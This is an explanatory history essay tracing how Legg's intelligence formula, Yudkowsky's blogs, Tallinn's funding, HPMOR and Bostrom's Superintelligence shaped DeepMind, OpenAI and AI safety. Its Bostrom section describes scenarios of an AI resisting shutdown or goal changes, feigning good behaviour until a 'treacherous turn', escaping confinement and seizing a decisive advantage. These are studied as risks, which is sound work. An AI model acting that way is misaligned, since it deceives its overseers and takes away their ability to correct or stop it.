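Legg's supervisor in Switzerland was Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learning agent. No computer could run AIXI, but it gave Legg a way to define intelligence without mentioning people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it informally as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and then turned this into a formula:

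$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. After each action, it returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.
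- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine.
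- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence. The symbol is a Greek upsilon.

To calculate it, take the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. Their example is a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everybody says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1 to 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Someone who answers 58 is marked wrong, although the question doesn't rule it out. Legg and Hutter concluded that preferring simple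 explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence.

Suppose only two environments exist. In the first, adapted from one of theirs, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. The second is chess. Rewards are scaled so that perfect play earns a total of 1 in each environment. If the shortest program for the alternating game is 5 bits long and the one for chess is 15 bits (real programs would be longer), the weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768.

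| Agent | Reward in alternating game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that can do nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| Simple learner that soon spots the pattern | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0281 |
| The same learner, with perfect chess added | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0282 |

The simple learner scores about 920 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter made the same point about Deep Blue, which played superb chess but would have been useless if somebody had changed the rules. The last row is harder to accept, because perfect chess is a remarkable achievement but raises the learner's score by only about 0.1%.

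The result also depends heavily on the reference machine. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 5 bits and the alternating game 15. Because the weights are powers of two, the chess program would then score more than 1,000 times as high as the learner. Legg and Hutter argued that switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, and that this amount is small for reasonable machines. But a change of only ten bits alters a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg later described the choice of machine to Patel as an unresolved part of the problem. He had come to think the natural choice was one that favored environments like those people live in.

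Other critics reject the use of Occam's razor altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using simplicity to set the weights. The objection has force, because people's preference for simple explanations in a test doesn't mean that the problems they face outside it are mostly simple.

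A more practical difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used sampling instead. By then Legg gave his address as DeepMind Technologies. He and Joel Veness generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. They let an agent interact with each one and averaged its rewards. They didn't have to apply the weights, because a random process produces a given program half as often for every extra bit of length. A randomly set bit in each program decided whether its rewards were reversed, so an agent acting at random would score zero on average. They ran each program with that bit on and again with it off to make the estimates more precise.

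BF environments are small, abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness wrote that a more complex reference machine could be closer to the real world, and that a moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

### From the formula to games

That description fits many video games. A game also has the other parts the formula needs, with the screen as the observations, the controls as the actions and the score as the reward. Testing one learning program on many games is therefore a rough, practical version of Legg and Hutter's sum. Programmers can't pass such a test by hard-coding the best strategy for a single game.

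Legg was thinking along these lines before DeepMind. In his Halloween talk, according to Wood, he described MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run. It had learned tic-tac-toe, paper-scissors-rock, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without being given the best strategies. In 2011, LessWrong asked him for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years. He chose a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and apply what it understood from one game to another.

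In 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. Its researchers trained a separate copy for each game but used the same learning method and settings throughout. This fits the formula well, but it doesn't prove that the formula was the reason for the work. Learning from rewards was already an established branch of AI, games take little computing power to run, and one of DeepMind's co-founders had been making games since he was a teenager.

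### What drew in Hassabis and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy from north London, designed video games and ran his own games company before starting a doctorate in neuroscience. The fullest source on him is *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow, the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Nearly all of those conversations took place long after the events, when Hassabis had a Nobel Prize and was running a large company.

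Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* stands out in Mallaby's account. Its hero, Ender Wiggin, is a gifted small boy who goes to a space station for brutal mental training because humanity's survival may depend on him. In TianPan.co's (2026) retelling, Hassabis felt that somebody had finally written a book about him. But he read it midway through his doctorate, after he had left the games industry to study the brain, so the novel can't have set him on that path. At most, it gave him a way to think about what he was already doing, and perhaps a larger idea of his part in it.

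His other stated motive was curiosity. Mallaby quotes him on the "screaming mystery" of the universe, which includes why anything exists and how consciousness arises. He saw an intelligent machine as a way to get answers. A LessWrong review of the biography points out that this motive is in tension with the first. A scientist who mostly wanted to understand reality could presumably let another laboratory build one first, while Ender wants to play the decisive part in a struggle between two kinds of intelligence.

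Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Legg had a forecast, a formula and a concern about safety, while Hassabis had a background in neuroscience and games. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Kurzweil or Yudkowsky got Hassabis interested in AI, but he chose a partner whom both had influenced.

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, came from neither background. TIME describes him as a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. As a student, he helped set up a telephone helpline for young British Muslims. His friendship with Hassabis and interest in social causes would be enough to explain why he joined a company that hoped to use AGI to solve humanity's problems. He admires Kurzweil, and endorsed Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* as "essential reading for anyone wanting to understand our exponential times", but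 that isn't evidence of what he was reading in 2010.

### The Singularity Summits and Thiel's money

The founders still needed an investor who would pay for research with no near-term product, and they found Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006 and its second in San Francisco in September 2007. Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, hosted the second summit's opening party at his house. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* reported perhaps 100 guests and listed him as an adviser to the institute.

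By the fourth summit, in New York in October 2009, the audience had grown to more than 800, and a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel and the philosopher David Chalmers. Forbes (2009) reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000.

On a panel at that summit, the moderator asked the speakers when each had realized that he wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". He didn't name a book or a person, but his account is still useful because he gave it in public before anyone had made or lost money on DeepMind.

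In 2010 the summit returned to San Francisco, and Legg was one of the speakers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive lists his talk as "Universal measures of intelligence". His work with Hutter had put him on the program of a conference whose best-known backer, Thiel, was one of the few rich investors who already took AGI seriously. Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Thiel invested $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind.

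Thiel may not deserve all the credit for the decision. The money came through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and Mallaby gives the leading role to another partner there, Luke Nosek. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby, Nosek argued for the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, while Thiel gave his partners the freedom to make unpopular bets. The two versions are compatible, since Hassabis could have met Thiel at the summit and still needed Nosek to argue for the deal inside the firm. Both men also had a financial reason to invest, because backing a successful AGI company early can make a fund a great deal of money, whether or not its partners worry about the singularity.

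## 2006 to 2014: the blogs that won over funders and safety researchers

Yudkowsky's blog posts were free to read, unlike the Singularity Summits, which drew people willing to pay several hundred dollars for a weekend of talks. The posts' readers included Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested in DeepMind, and several of the first people to make a career of AI safety.

### Reasoning first, AI later

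Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog connected with the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were its main writers, and for about two years Yudkowsky posted nearly every day. The essays were mostly about how people fool themselves rather than about superintelligence. In April 2009 a reader set out to summarize each of Yudkowsky's posts in one sentence (Zahra, 2009). The first summary, of "The Martial Art of Rationality", was "Rationality is a technique to be trained", and the next two posts on the list were about why truth is worth having and what a bias is.

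Longer series followed on probability, evolution, quantum physics and ethics, which readers call the Sequences. Yudkowsky left his main argument about self-improving AI until late 2008, so regular readers had two years of lessons in reasoning first. In early 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could write their own posts. For the first couple of months, its organizers asked users not to bring up AGI or the singularity.

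Yudkowsky gave his reasons that March in a LessWrong post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He wrote that many causes gain when more people reason well, because seeing the case for them takes a little more rationality than usual, and he called this a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site. His own institute was an extreme example of such a cause. After years of slow progress, he had turned to "creating rationalists", expecting that some of them would then see the point of his work.

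In most of the post, he urges restraint. He accepted that many of his rationalists would campaign for atheism or legal marijuana, and he asked advocates of every cause to stop calling it the best possible use of people's money. He argued that calling a project "a cool thing" motivated donors about as well and was much easier to defend. He also hoped that people with interests few others shared would find each other, since there might be ten of them in any given city if they all identified as rationalists.

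This patience probably made the AI argument more persuasive, because readers who have watched someone be right about small things for a year are inclined to trust him on a large one. It also makes his readers' agreement weaker evidence that he was right, since he had taught them what good reasoning looks like.

Some readers became donors. In late 2010 Michael Anissimov announced the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, in which Tallinn and another businessman, Edwin Evans, offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute. After a former visiting fellow of the institute copied the appeal to LessWrong, readers reported their donations in public replies. One gave $2,700, "the current balance of my bank account", another wrote a check for $13,200, and a student gave $100. When the official total stood at $8,500, a commenter calculated that donations mentioned on the page accounted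 for about $6,700 of it. If that count was right, LessWrong readers had supplied nearly four-fifths of the money by then.

The donor who had emptied a bank account set off a long argument about whether this was rational. One commenter did a sum in "utils", or units of value. The donation was worth 27 utils, and a donor with no savings had a 3% chance of losing his job and suffering hardship worth minus 300:

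0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300 = 17.19

Keeping the money came out at only 0.97, far below giving it all away. Someone else replied that he too could pick numbers to make either option look better. As the exchange illustrates, the blogs taught readers to state their assumptions precisely enough for others to attack them, but the precision didn't make the assumptions any more reliable.

### How Tallinn was persuaded

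Tallinn trained in physics in Estonia and wrote much of the software behind Skype. After eBay bought the company in 2005, he sold his shares and was looking for something to do. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018), the fullest account of what followed, reports that in 2007 he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". The essay mixes computer code, quantum physics and quotations from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. It opens with a countdown from the first molecule that copied itself to the invention of the computer, and predicts that in less than thirty years "it will end".

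Yudkowsky wrote the essay that first caught Tallinn's attention in 1996, when he still welcomed the singularity and had not yet come to fear superintelligence. Tallinn encountered his warnings later. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone. Reading them took most of a year.

Anyone reading in that order would follow Yudkowsky's change of mind and then, near the end, reach his posts on recursive self-improvement, his version of Good's intelligence explosion. One from December 2008 argues roughly as follows:

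1. Evolution improved brains, and brains improve technology, but in both cases whatever does the improving stays much the same. People can't redesign their own brains.
2. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the very thing that does the improving.
3. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the process soon peters out. If each makes the next one easier, it runs away.
4. For growth to be steady and manageable, the returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which is unlikely.

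If the process gets out of control, the AI will still have the goals it started with when nobody can correct it. Hanson disagreed on the same blog. He expected useful innovations to come from many places and spread through trade and copying, so that no single machine would leap ahead of the whole economy. The dispute is largely about the fourth step. Yudkowsky supported it mostly with the history of evolution and human technology, since nobody had a self-improving AI to measure.

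In a talk to AI researchers in about January 2015, Tallinn explained why the argument had persuaded him. He said programmers learn that computers always do exactly what someone tells them and almost never what the person wanted. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show that a machine may push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. If somebody programs a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible, the passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. Adding a speed limit doesn't solve the problem, because the car still accelerates and brakes as hard as it can.

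Programming had also taught him to trust logic. He said that if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, people should judge it without regard to who is making it. That is a good reason to overlook Yudkowsky's lack of a degree but a weaker one to accept the conclusion, because a bug-free program can still give a wrong answer if its input is false. The argument takes as an input the claim that improvements will keep making further improvements easier, and that claim could be false.

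When he had finished reading, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in March 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. In the 2015 talk, Tallinn said he left the meeting convinced that the argument deserved to be taken seriously, but his email shows that the reading had already mostly convinced him.

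Tallinn gave the institute $5,000 and then looked for objections. The institute's staff said he spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area in search of a good rebuttal and found none, according to notes by Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell. The staff were trying to impress GiveWell, and the result of such a search depends on who is asked, but few donors search for objections this way. By the time of the *Popular Science* article, he had given the institute more than $600,000 and the Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000.

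No other founder or funder so far has left such clear evidence that a text led to a decision. Tallinn names the writer, an email from the time confirms what he thought before they met, and he then provided funding. He was easy to recruit because he had a fortune and no job. On the Manifold podcast in 2020 (*Jaan Tallinn*), he said he was naturally drawn to ideas that sound crazy but would be extremely important if true. Another author might have reached him eventually, though it is hard to say who else was publishing such arguments at that length in 2007.

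### The man in the taxi

Tallinn soon noticed that influential people, apart from Thiel, ignored these arguments. He concluded that they were judging the arguments by their source's reputation, and decided to back them with his own.

Jaan Tallinn won over Huw Price, a philosopher who shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled asking Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn replied that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew about the intelligence explosion and that the idea came from I. J. Good, but he had never met anyone who considered it so pressing, least of all a software developer with his "feet so firmly on the ground".

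Price had already come across the idea in writing about the future, but he acted on it only after Tallinn, a practical engineer, said much the same thing in person. Tallinn was talking about AI in that taxi because he had read Yudkowsky's posts, so the posts influenced Price indirectly, through someone he found easier to believe.

Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn had been that day, but he offered his own argument for concern. Human intelligence evolved under tight limits, such as a skull that has to fit through the birth canal and a body that runs on a modest number of calories. Machines don't have those limits, and he saw no good reason to be confident that people would fare reasonably well once machines overtook them. He was also well placed to act, because he was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist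 Martin Rees, who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology.

Price introduced the two men, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000. The centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which he described to *Popular Science* as "gateway drugs" that might lead people on to AI. He liked to joke that CSER's main contribution was to answer the question "existential risks? says who?" In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others to bring together AI researchers and people worried about AI. Tegmark hosted the conference where Tallinn gave his talk.

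Tallinn's reputation did little to persuade the very rich. Thiel had warned him that trying to recruit wealthy people was pointless. Tallinn told *Manifold* that he then talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so", surely a rough figure, with very little success. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz did take up the cause, but they had become interested independently of him.

He had more success getting AI companies to listen, because he could invest in them. Early in 2011 he saw Demis Hassabis present his research at a conference and walked up to him afterward. The conversation led him to invest in DeepMind and join its board. He said he invested in companies so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. Legg, who was at DeepMind, had been worrying about Friendly AI in public since at least 2009, so the subject wasn't new to everyone there.

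Over lunch, Hassabis showed Tallinn a video of DeepMind's Atari program, which had discovered that it could beat the game *Breakout* by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired it, but also thought he was watching a toy model of how a disaster would begin. He told *Manifold* that every time DeepMind invented something, it felt like "shaving off years from the timeline". He had helped pay for those inventions, so Yudkowsky's warnings had brought money to an AGI company as well as to the people worried about AGI. Tallinn later invested in Anthropic too.

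### The Harry Potter novel

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) free online in installments. In J. K. Rowling's books Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who hate anything unusual, but in Yudkowsky's version his aunt has married a professor, and Harry arrives at wizard school ready to test his teachers' spells by experiment. An encyclopedia article describes the novel as a way of promoting LessWrong and the skills taught there, though Yudkowsky says the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of fan fiction. By the end Harry plans to use the Philosopher's Stone to make everyone immortal, a goal much like the Extropians'.

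The book contains little about AI. It drew people in by making some readers curious about its author. Sonia Joseph, whom Bloomberg Businessweek profiled in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, read it four times in her teens, starting at 14. She felt out of place at her suburban high school, and says the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders". She then looked for Yudkowsky's other writing and found his warnings about AI.

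The novel also had readers who were already successful in technology. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, read the installments as they came out. According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear Was Minor Character in HPMOR*, his cameo in the book was a birthday gift. Yudkowsky gave cameos to readers who had made fan art or whose friends had.

Supporters of AI safety came to see the book as a way to reach mathematically gifted teenagers. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds effective altruist projects, awarded $28,000 to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads. Defenders of the grant argued that the book taught habits of judgment that olympiad winners often lack. Critics objected to spending $43 a copy on fan fiction that was free online. The pandemic then kept the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad from meeting in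 person.

A separate effort in Russia was much larger. Mikhail Samin and his colleagues printed about 21,000 copies with crowdfunded money, and in December 2022 began sending them to olympiad winners who asked for one. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) reported that they had contact details for about 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medalists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, but nobody had time to follow up. The only result he could point to was that a couple of recipients won a fellowship after some of them were emailed about it.

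In the comments under Samin's post, two medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed about his plan to give HPMOR to potential researchers. One, who had "partially got into AI safety because of reading HPMOR 10 years ago", thought it extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in it. Samin claimed that approximately everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had got into the field because of the book. He knows many of these people, but he gave no list, and he had put years of work and a good deal of his own money into printing the book.

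Alex Turner's case suggests a smaller role for HPMOR. Turner, one of eleven researchers profiled in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, read HPMOR in college in 2016. A year later, while working on a doctorate in AI, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that AI safety was a big problem. He then changed his research topic and his supervisor. HPMOR may have made him more receptive to Bostrom's argument.

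### What the institute wanted people to do

The Singularity Institute needed recruits for work that hardly existed anywhere else. It was a small operation. According to Karnofsky's notes from a conversation in February 2011, it cost about $500,000 a year to run and had taken in somewhat more than that over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000. Visiting fellows received room and board for two or three months, and some also received $1,500 a month. Staff said the fellowship program had almost paid for itself in donations, which suggests that some fellows, or people they knew, became donors.

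The central research question was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own source code without ever changing its overall goal. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance of it surviving 1,000 rewrites would be only about 37%. Staff and fellows also worked on decision theory, tried to publish papers to raise the institute's prestige, and did "evangelism", the notes' term for getting more people interested so that the institute could one day assemble a team to build a friendly AI. The fellows were also thinking about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens, and Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the research on nutrition.

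Karnofsky had read the same blogs as many of the donors. GiveWell had written on its own blog in June 2010 that it knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with Vassar. By 2011 he accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he wouldn't recommend donating. He found little in the institute's record impressive, and the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He suggested that if its staff really had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as speech recognition software. They answered that publishing anything that helped people build AGI could work against their mission. When they told him about Tallinn, he said that talking to Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. Like Price, he had read the argument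 and wanted to hear it from somebody with achievements in software.

In 2012 Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil acquired the Singularity Summit and the "Singularity" brand, according to London Futurists' *The AI disconnect*. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The early researchers

Justin Shovelain, another of the eleven interviewees, was reading Yudkowsky before either blog existed. From about 2003 he followed a mailing list called SL4, where Yudkowsky and others discussed AI and transhumanism. He chose his university courses in mathematics, physics and computer science based on how much they might help him reduce existential risks. After starting a doctorate, he contacted the institute, joined the fellows program and gave up the degree.

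Ramana Kumar learned about AI safety from blog posts and got a job in the field through people he met later. The interviewer says he started on LessWrong in 2008, but the site launched in 2009, so he may have begun with Overcoming Bias. The Sequences introduced him to existential risk and alignment while he was working on a doctorate about using computers to check proofs. He kept working on proof checking until he applied to a MIRI workshop, where he met Benya Fallenstein. They began a project together, and Tallinn's Future of Life Institute gave them a grant for it. DeepMind was then setting up a safety team and hired him in the second round.

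Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google when he posted *On saving the world* on LessWrong in early 2014, shortly before he joined MIRI. The post, which he called a "rationalist coming-of-age story", begins with his Catholic childhood and sets out to explain what convinced "a young Nate to try and save the world". He had that ambition before he had a job in AI safety, so at most he can have learned from the blogs what the world needed saving from. He certainly got from them the name "rationalist" for what he had become. On joining MIRI he wrote, "I turn my skills towards saving the universe". In 2015, *Taking the reins at MIRI* announced that Soares was becoming MIRI's director and told LessWrong readers that their community had played "a key role" in its history.

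In 2013, while still a graduate student, Paul Christiano wrote a draft paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others, which came out of MIRI's research on how a machine can reason about its own beliefs. The paper is good evidence that he was working with the LessWrong circle by then, but it doesn't show that a blog post led him there. He also co-founded the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a mathematics camp for high school students. Filan (2021) mentions the camp and his positions at several safety organizations when introducing him on a podcast, but doesn't say what first drew him in. Christiano finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on the alignment of language models.

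## 2014 to 2015: Superintelligence and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they co-founded OpenAI. Christiano joined in 2017, when OpenAI was about a year old.

### From the Extropians to Oxford

Bostrom had been on the Extropians mailing list with Yudkowsky, but his first inspiration was nineteenth-century German philosophy. In 1989, as a Swedish teenager, he read a library volume of it in a forest clearing and had what *The New Yorker* later called "a euphoric insight" into how much a person could learn. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he then left school to study at home, took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and exchanged emails with other transhumanists in his spare time. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

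By 2001 Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks, including nanotechnology and machine intelligence, which he feared could stop humanity from reaching a transhuman future. In his best-known example, an AI has orders to increase a factory's paperclip output. If it can improve itself, it ends up turning the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

The money for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute came from another futurist writer, James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million, a small part of which paid for the institute. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point in winning Martin over, although according to institute legend he did it at a university dinner. Bostrom said he can't remember which dinner was which, and Martin has died.

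Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, and later Eric Drexler, the author of *Engines of Creation*. The institute's early work was mostly about the ethics of enhancing humans. In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, its staff spent more time on AI. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew into the whole book.

### The argument of the book

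*Superintelligence* begins with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows want an owl to help them build nests, so they go looking for an owl's egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl, and the others ignore him.

Bostrom's central argument has three steps:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still want nothing except paperclips.
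2. Most final goals give a machine the same reasons to do certain things along the way, which he calls instrumental convergence. Whether it wants to make paperclips or cure diseases, it will get further with more energy and raw materials, and it will fail if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goal.
3. The first superintelligence may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

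If all three steps hold, the goal of the first such machine could determine what happens to everyone, and its makers would get one chance to choose it. Testing might not help, because a machine that wanted to protect its goal would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn."

Yudkowsky had denied the first step in 1996, when he believed that every superintelligence would find the same correct goal. Some philosophers still find a version of this view plausible. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a follower of Kant might expect a more rational being to be more moral, while a follower of Hume would expect it only to get better at achieving whatever it already wanted.

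A more practical objection is that the thesis is only about what is possible, and engineers don't pick goals at random. Bostrom answered that a goal like calculating digits of pi is much easier to program than one that includes everything people care about. That is a good answer if somebody has to write the goal by hand. It is weaker for a system that learns from huge amounts of human writing, though nobody can yet reliably check what goals such a system has learned.

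The second step of Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines having a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out, a machine ordered to fetch coffee has to stay switched on to fetch it. Critics still often said that Bostrom was giving machines human instincts. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence.

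Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute, made a stronger objection. In 2019 he argued that superintelligence could be many separate services, each with a limited task, rather than one agent with plans for the whole future. Surviving until tomorrow would not help a translation program do a job that it finishes in a second. The disagreement is then about whether people will be content with such services or will build machines with open-ended goals anyway.

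The third step depends on speed. If machines take decades to go from human level to far beyond it, several groups will be close behind the leader. If they take a week, a rival who is three months behind is too late. Even in the race for the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union was only about four years behind the United States. Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

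Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is how fast it rises. $O$ is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort that each further improvement takes. Once the system does most of the work on itself, $O$ rises along with $I$, and the outcome depends on what happens to $R$. Suppose that $O$ equals $I$, and that the system starts at an intelligence of 1 and at first improves at a rate of 100% a year:

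| As the system gets more intelligent, recalcitrance... | Intelligence after 6 months | After 11 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises with the square of intelligence | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| stays the same | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| falls in proportion | 2 | 12 | infinite after 12 months |

These numbers are only an illustration, and physical limits would take effect well before infinity. But they show that the first six months might tell us little about which row the world is in.

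Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around human level. For example, a machine that had just learned to understand what it read could go through most of the world's libraries at once. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a faster one. Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky about this in 2008, was not convinced by the book either. In 2018 Christiano argued that somewhat weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, giving people plenty of warning. Nobody had measured recalcitrance, so the argument about speed rested largely on analogies.

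### How readers took it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Bill Gates praised it. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, written for the journal *Futures* while he was at Arizona State University. He later worked at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI, but he was probably already interested in the subject, since he reviewed the book within months of its publication. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth first picked out a survey in which AI experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040. Hogarth became the first head of the British government's AI safety taskforce in 2023.

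Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, disliked the politics he saw in Bostrom's book. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence* (2015), he read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on it, a group that might not have included Goertzel.

### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published. In June 2014, a few weeks before the book came out in Britain, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology, and he brought up *The Terminator*. In early August he tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book may have strengthened his existing fear or given him better arguments for it.

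He then gave money to Bostrom's institute. Ough calls this donation the first major funding for technical AI safety work. Thiel had already been funding the Singularity Institute for years, so Ough's claim depends on what counts as major.

Altman's opinions changed more visibly. In 2014 he took over Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. That February he had written a short, cheerful blog post called "AI". He recommended AI as a trend people were ignoring, thought most were too pessimistic about its chances, and hoped computers would get good at doing things while people got good at thinking.

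A year later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The essay closely follows the first two steps of Bostrom's argument. Altman wrote that a machine needn't be evil to wipe people out, because most goals could make use of resources that people now use. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will toward bacteria. He called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

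*Superintelligence* came out between Altman's two posts, and he praised it in the second, which is good evidence that it affected how he thought about AI. The evidence that the book alone changed his mind is weaker, because Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also warned publicly about AI between the two posts, and Altman was talking to people who had been making these arguments for years.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his second post, which the LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full. They included Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. By early 2015, then, Altman was in contact with people in this circle as well as reading their work. He also mentioned "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", in which a confined AI tries to talk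 its way out, a subject Yudkowsky had made familiar to his readers.

Altman told readers who wanted to guess a date to start from about 100 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and five firings a second. He left the multiplication to them:

100 trillion × 5 = 500 trillion (5 × 10¹⁴) signals a second.

Kurzweil had made his estimate the same way in 1999, with the same two counts, but he allowed 200 calculations a second for each connection, so his total is 40 times higher. Both counts are standard in textbooks, so Altman may not have got them from Kurzweil.

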